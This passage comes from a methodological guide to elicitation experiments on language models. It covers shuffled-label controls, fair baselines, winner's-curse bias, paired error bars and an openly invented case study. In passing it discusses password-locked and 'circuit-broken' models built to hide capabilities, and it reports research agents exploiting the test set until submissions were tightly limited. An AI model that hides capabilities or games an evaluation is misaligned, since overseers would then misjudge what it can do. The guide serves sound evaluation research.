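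A high score on the easy task could come from recognition alone, so it doesn't show that the model uses the labels. To test whether it does, the experimenter needs a rule that the model can learn only from the labels, for example that the "better" answer is always the shorter one. The experimenter then runs the same prompt with correct labels and with shuffled ones. Shuffling keeps the number of As and Bs the same but assigns them to different items. It should leave exactly half of the labels correct, so that they carry no information about the rule. If accuracy drops to about 50% with the shuffled labels, the model was learning from the correct ones.

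The choice of control task can hide differences between models. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), shuffling the labels barely affected a 0.13B model but clearly hurt models of 0.5B and 1B. Cutting the demonstrations from ten to one produced the same pattern on 19 small tasks that each required a simple input-output rule. On 14 standard benchmarks, though, going from three demonstrations to one changed almost nothing at any size, so an experiment that used only those benchmarks would have missed the difference.

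Testing several numbers of demonstrations, as suggested earlier, will identify a model that needs many of them to improve, but the meaning of a flat curve depends on the model's accuracy. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) argues that models with strong prior knowledge of a task should gain less from demonstrations, and reports this pattern when it compares proprietary models with open ones. If accuracy stays at 90%, the model probably didn't need the demonstrations, whereas a model that stays at 50% wasn't helped by them.

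The last control is to run the same prompt and questions on a larger model of the same family. If that model does well, the prompt is usable and the labels make sense. If it does badly, the experimenter learns little, because Lim and Lim's tests showed that a larger model in the same family doesn't always benefit from demonstrations.

### Checking for the knowledge

According to Greenblatt and colleagues, a model exhibits a capability if it answers well with the prompt at hand, and possesses it if it would answer well with some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. If the capability is translating French words, a prompt asking the model to answer as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary isn't.

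By this definition, it is very hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since a better prompt might always exist. A test can therefore only provide evidence that the knowledge is present. The most useful test is light fine-tuning on correct labels, with several training-set sizes from about 16 to 1,000 examples. Stopping at 16 would be a mistake for a two-way choice, because the password-locked models described earlier needed a few hundred examples on multiple-choice questions.

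Fine-tuning may teach the model a task as well as elicit an ability it already had, and a second run with shuffled labels helps to separate the two. Any gain that remains with shuffled labels can't have come from the information in the labels, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed. If the gain disappears, the correct labels may have taught the task or may only have helped to elicit the ability.

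Researchers can also run the new method on a model with a known capability, such as a password-locked one, as METR suggests. If the method can't bring out a capability the model has, the fault probably lies in the method or its implementation. The test task should resemble the real one, because a prompting method that works on multiple-choice questions could still be useless for writing code. *The Elicitation Game* tested password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, whose training disrupts their internal activations on chosen inputs. Prompting recovered the hidden capability in both types on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it in the circuit-broken models when the task was writing code.

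### From result patterns to conclusions

In this table, "high" means clearly above chance and "few-shot" means a prompt with correct labels. The first three columns refer to the small model.

| Easy task, few-shot | Real task, few-shot | Real task, light fine-tuning | Larger sibling, real task, few-shot | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Chance | Any | Any | The prompt or scoring is broken, or the model can't use this format. Methods that rely on prompts are untested. |
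| High | Chance | High | Chance or not run | The model has the knowledge or learns it quickly, but the prompt doesn't bring it out. Fine-tuning is the baseline to beat. |
| High | Chance | High | High | As above, and the prompt itself is sound. Methods based on in-context learning belong on the larger model. |
| High | Chance | Chance | High | The task is learnable, but the small model shows no sign of the knowledge. The experiment should move to the larger model. |
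| High | Chance | Chance | Chance or not run | There is no evidence of the knowledge anywhere. The labels may be bad, and this testbed can't judge any elicitation method. |
| High | High, and the same with shuffled labels | High | Any | The demonstrations only identify the task. Methods that need the model to learn from labels in its prompt are untested. |
| High | High, and lower with shuffled labels | High | Any | The test is fair, and a method that does badly here has failed. |

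As described earlier, few-shot prompting should not be the only baseline in the second row's case. When few-shot prompting and light fine-tuning both score at chance, as in the fifth row, a new method will probably score near chance too, however good it is.

### When a method has failed

A method has failed if the model passed the controls, the method had the same labels and tuning as its rivals, and its gain was too small to matter. Unless the first two conditions are met, a low score does not show that the method was fairly tested. By this standard, the method that gained half a point on Claude Sonnet 4 has not been fairly tested there, since Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that their prompt was at fault.

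Researchers should choose the smallest gain that would matter before seeing the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests adapted from earlier work by Kaplan that fixed its bounds in advance. Suppose the smallest gain that would matter is 3 points and the method gains 0.5. If the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 2.5, every plausible value is below 3 and the method has failed. If it runs from −3.8 to 4.8, the method could be either useful or harmful, and the experiment needs more test questions.

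### The same effort for the baseline

Weak baselines are an old problem in language modelling. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) retuned several kinds of network with a large automatic search. After retuning, the LSTM, a standard design from the 1990s, beat newer networks that had appeared to surpass it. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that if researchers don't select their baselines the same way they select their own method, the baselines may be weak and the method's advantage misleading.

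Giving two methods equal effort can mean using different settings for each. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) compared two language model designs. With the same training settings, the flat design had the lower prediction loss by 0.199 nats (the unit of that loss). When each design had its own search over eight settings, the hierarchical one had the lower loss by 0.235 nats. The search used a single random seed, so it doesn't settle which design is better, but it does show that one shared setting can favour either side.

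NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators always to score outputs in the same way but allows more variation in how the model produces them, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do. For an elicitation experiment, this means using the same scoring rule and test set for all methods, but a separate prompt search for each. If the new method had eight attempts, few-shot prompting should also have eight, spread over its format, its demonstrations and their order. Evaluators should apply corrections such as calibration or averaging over both answer orders to every prompted method that can use them.

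Researchers tend to undercount their attempts at tuning their own method. Most of this tuning happens during development, over weeks of small changes that nobody records, while they spend only an afternoon at the end on the baseline. NAAIMES recommends logging every setting that evaluators tried and discarded so that others can judge whether the test was fair. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute likewise asks its researchers to report negative results.

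### True few-shot selection

Labelled examples can also affect a few-shot score without appearing in the prompt. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) points out that researchers had often chosen prompts using large labelled validation sets, then reported the results as learning from a handful of examples. The paper calls this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the experimenter chooses the prompt using only the examples that go into it.

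They compared the two on nine models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to GPT-3 175B, using 41 kinds of factual question. Each kind had about 12 candidate wordings and five labelled examples. One way to choose a wording without more labels is cross-validation:

1. Put four of the five examples in the prompt and record the probability the model gives to the fifth one's answer.
2. Repeat with each example left out in turn, and average over different orders.
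3. Choose the wording that makes the left-out answers most probable.

The chosen wordings scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, closing only 20–40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. Perez and colleagues identified the best wordings by their test accuracy, so part of that gap is probably due to luck. In models from 0.1B to 6.7B, cross-validation beat a randomly chosen wording only about 56% of the time. About a quarter of the time, it lowered accuracy by about 13 points. Using more computation or up to 40 examples did not clearly help.

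Using held-out labels to choose a prompt can reverse a comparison of model sizes. A smaller model with a prompt chosen this way often beat a larger one whose prompt was chosen without those labels. A larger model from the same family is therefore a poor control unless its prompt is chosen the same way as the small model's.

Earlier sections described cases in which 50 or 250 labels were enough to pick a good fine-tuned model or a good order of demonstrations. Whether a set of labels is large enough depends on how much the candidates differ in accuracy. Fifty labels are enough to rule out a terrible prompt but not to choose reliably between two good ones. If two prompts produce different answers on 20% of questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 6.3 percentage points with 50 labels, 2.8 with 250 and 1.0 with 2,000.

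Perez and colleagues recommend counting every label that influenced any decision, as in the earlier comparison of 16 and 66 labels. If the new method has no extra labels for choosing settings, the fair baseline is the average performance of several prompts written in advance. Choosing among those prompts with a handful of examples is hardly better than choosing at random.

Methods that claim to need no labels should follow the same rule. CLIP is an image model known for zero-shot classification, but Perez and colleagues noticed from its released code that its developers had tuned its prompts and label names on the 1.28 million labelled images in ImageNet's training set. The developers reported that tuning the prompts alone improved performance by 5 points. An elicitation method also depends on labels if its settings were chosen using labelled data, even if the algorithm itself takes no labels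 as input.

### How much of a gain is noise

A test set is a sample of the questions that the researchers could have asked, so accuracy varies with the sample. For accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error is

$$ \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.022 $$

or 2.2 points at 60% accuracy on 500 questions. If the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is 10 points, this is 0.22 in performance gap recovered (PGR), and a 95% confidence interval extends 0.43 in each direction. A reported PGR of 0.5 could then be anything from 0.07 to 0.93, even if the supervisor's and the ceiling's scores were exact. They aren't. If all three scores had independent errors of this size, the standard error at a PGR of 0.5 would rise to about 0.27.

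Choosing prompts on the test set also adds a bias. Suppose eight prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the researchers report the one that scores highest. The largest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score will be about 1.42 × 2.2, or 3.1 points, too high. That is equivalent to 0.31 in PGR, even though the chosen prompt is no better than the others. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and tests whether different ways of reporting a tuned score change the conclusion about whether tuning beat the default.

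The real figure is lower because the eight errors aren't independent. All eight prompts face the same questions and the same model, so an unusually easy sample raises all their scores together, which gives no single prompt an advantage. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected bias is

$$ 1.42 \times \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho} $$

This comes to 2.2 points at ρ = 0.5 and 1.4 points at ρ = 0.8. The bias also shrinks when one prompt really is much better than the rest, because the researchers would pick it on almost any sample.

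A separate final set removes this bias. NAAIMES suggests using two to five items for exploring, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, but says the absolute sizes matter more than the percentages. It calls reporting results on the tuning data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Limiting the number of test submissions is a weaker remedy. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that only an extreme limit, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours, suppressed their agents' exploitation of the test set.

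Shared questions, which reduce the bias, also make comparisons more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between two models question by question. Suppose that on 500 questions a new method is right and the baseline wrong on 50, and the reverse happens on 30. The method leads by 4 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the lead could easily be chance. The paired formula is

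$$ \text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right)} $$

where b and c are the two counts, 50 and 30. This gives 1.8 points and an interval from 0.5 to 7.5, which excludes zero.

These error bars can be too narrow because the formula treats related questions, such as several pairs of responses to one request, as independent. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension test. The formula also leaves out variation from the choice and order of the demonstrations. In the earlier tests of Qwen2.5 3B, order alone gave a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which would raise the standard error of a single prompt's score from 2.2 to about 2.5. An easy check is to compare the baseline with itself, using two random sets of demonstrations. The true difference is zero, so if the scores often differ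 by more than the error bars allow, the bars are too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates both paired and grouped errors.

### A complete case on a 4B base model

In this invented example, a team wants a 4B base model to judge which of two answers people preferred. Their new method shows the model 64 correctly labelled pairs, has it label 2,000 more, and then fine-tunes it on those labels. They have another 100 labelled pairs for choosing settings, 1,000 for diagnosing problems and 1,000 for the final test. Before starting, they decide that a gain of less than 3 points is not worth having.

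On a first trial, the new method scores 54% and a prompt with the same 64 demonstrations scores 53%. Before deciding whether in-context learning fails in small models, the team runs the on-topic control. The model scores only 61% on this task, which should be trivial. It assigns a total probability of only 0.3 to A and B, and it chooses A on 85% of the questions. The prompt ends with a space, so the team removes it, averages over both orders of the answers, and runs everything again.

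| Test on the 4B model | Original prompt | Repaired prompt |
|---|---|---|
| On-topic answer, 16 demonstrations | 61% | 97% |
| Shorter answer, 64 demonstrations, correct labels | 52% | 91% |
| Shorter answer, 64 demonstrations, shuffled labels | 50% | 49% |
| Preferences, zero-shot | 51% | 55% |
| Preferences, 64 demonstrations, correct labels | 53% | 62% |
| Preferences, 64 demonstrations, shuffled labels | 52% | 57% |

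The model can learn an arbitrary rule from labels, but slowly. Its accuracy at choosing the shorter answer is 54% with four demonstrations and 70% with 16, so a five-shot test would have missed most of this ability. On preferences, its accuracy is 5 points higher with correct labels than with shuffled ones. The 14B model from the same family reaches 70% with the same prompt, and the 4B model reaches 72% after fine-tuning on correct labels for the 2,000 pairs. These results match the last row of the earlier table, so the comparison can go ahead.

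The team now compares eight settings for each method on the 100 tuning pairs. With so few pairs, this is only a little better than choosing a setting at random, but no method has an advantage. The team then runs each method once on the final 1,000 pairs.

| Method | Labels used, with tuning | Accuracy | New method's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 100 | 55% | 11 (7.7 to 14.3) |
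| Few-shot prompt | 164 | 62% | 4 (1.1 to 6.9) |
| Fine-tuning on the 64 labels | 164 | 65% | 1 (−1.9 to 3.9) |
| New method | 164 | 66% | |

The first trial tested the prompt rather than the method. With a working prompt, the method scores 12 points higher because the model produces much better labels for its own training. It reliably beats few-shot prompting, although its true lead could be smaller than the 3 points the team was looking for. The comparison with plain fine-tuning is undecided because the interval for the method's lead includes both zero and 3 points. About 2,300 test questions would narrow that interval to 1.9 points either way. If the lead stayed at 1 point, the team could then conclude that the method adds nothing worthwhile to fine-tuning on the same 64 labels.

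The method would have looked like a success if the report had included only the comparisons with prompts, and like a failure if testing had stopped after the first trial.

### What the controls cannot settle

The controls take little compute for one prompt format but much more for a search over many. Testing one format with 4, 16 and 64 demonstrations, correct and shuffled labels, three sets of demonstrations and 300 questions uses about 31 million tokens if each demonstration and question is 200 tokens long. A 4B model would take roughly 20 minutes on a processor that sustains 200 trillion operations per second. Eight formats would take nearly three hours, or about ten hours with a 14B model from the same family. Reusing the computation for shared demonstrations cuts these times greatly. A group with little computing power could run the easy task and the shuffled-label test first, and search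 over formats only if the model fails them.

Some model families have no larger member, or none that the researchers can run. A larger model from another family is a weaker substitute, because its tokenizer and training data differ, so a prompt that suits one model may not suit the other. Without any larger model, it is hard to tell whether a small model does poorly because of its own limits or because the labels are bad. Having a person answer 100 of the questions would at least show whether the labels make sense.

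A model can pass every control and still fail on the real task for reasons the controls didn't cover. For example, it may be able to choose the on-topic or the shorter answer, which depends on one obvious feature, but fail on a preference that depends on a dozen subtle ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which tested safeguards against false discoveries on models including Pythia models of up to 410M, similarly argues that a safeguard may correctly reject the null cases chosen to test it and still let others through.

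Controls of graded difficulty narrow this gap. Between the on-topic task and the full preference task, a team could test pairs where one answer contains a plain factual error, then pairs on which all the human raters agreed. METR expects success to fall fairly smoothly as tasks get harder. A model that scores 97%, 85% and 70% on the three easier tasks and 55% on the full task has probably reached the limit of its ability. If it scores 97% on all three and 50% on the full task, the team should look for a bug in the full task's prompt.
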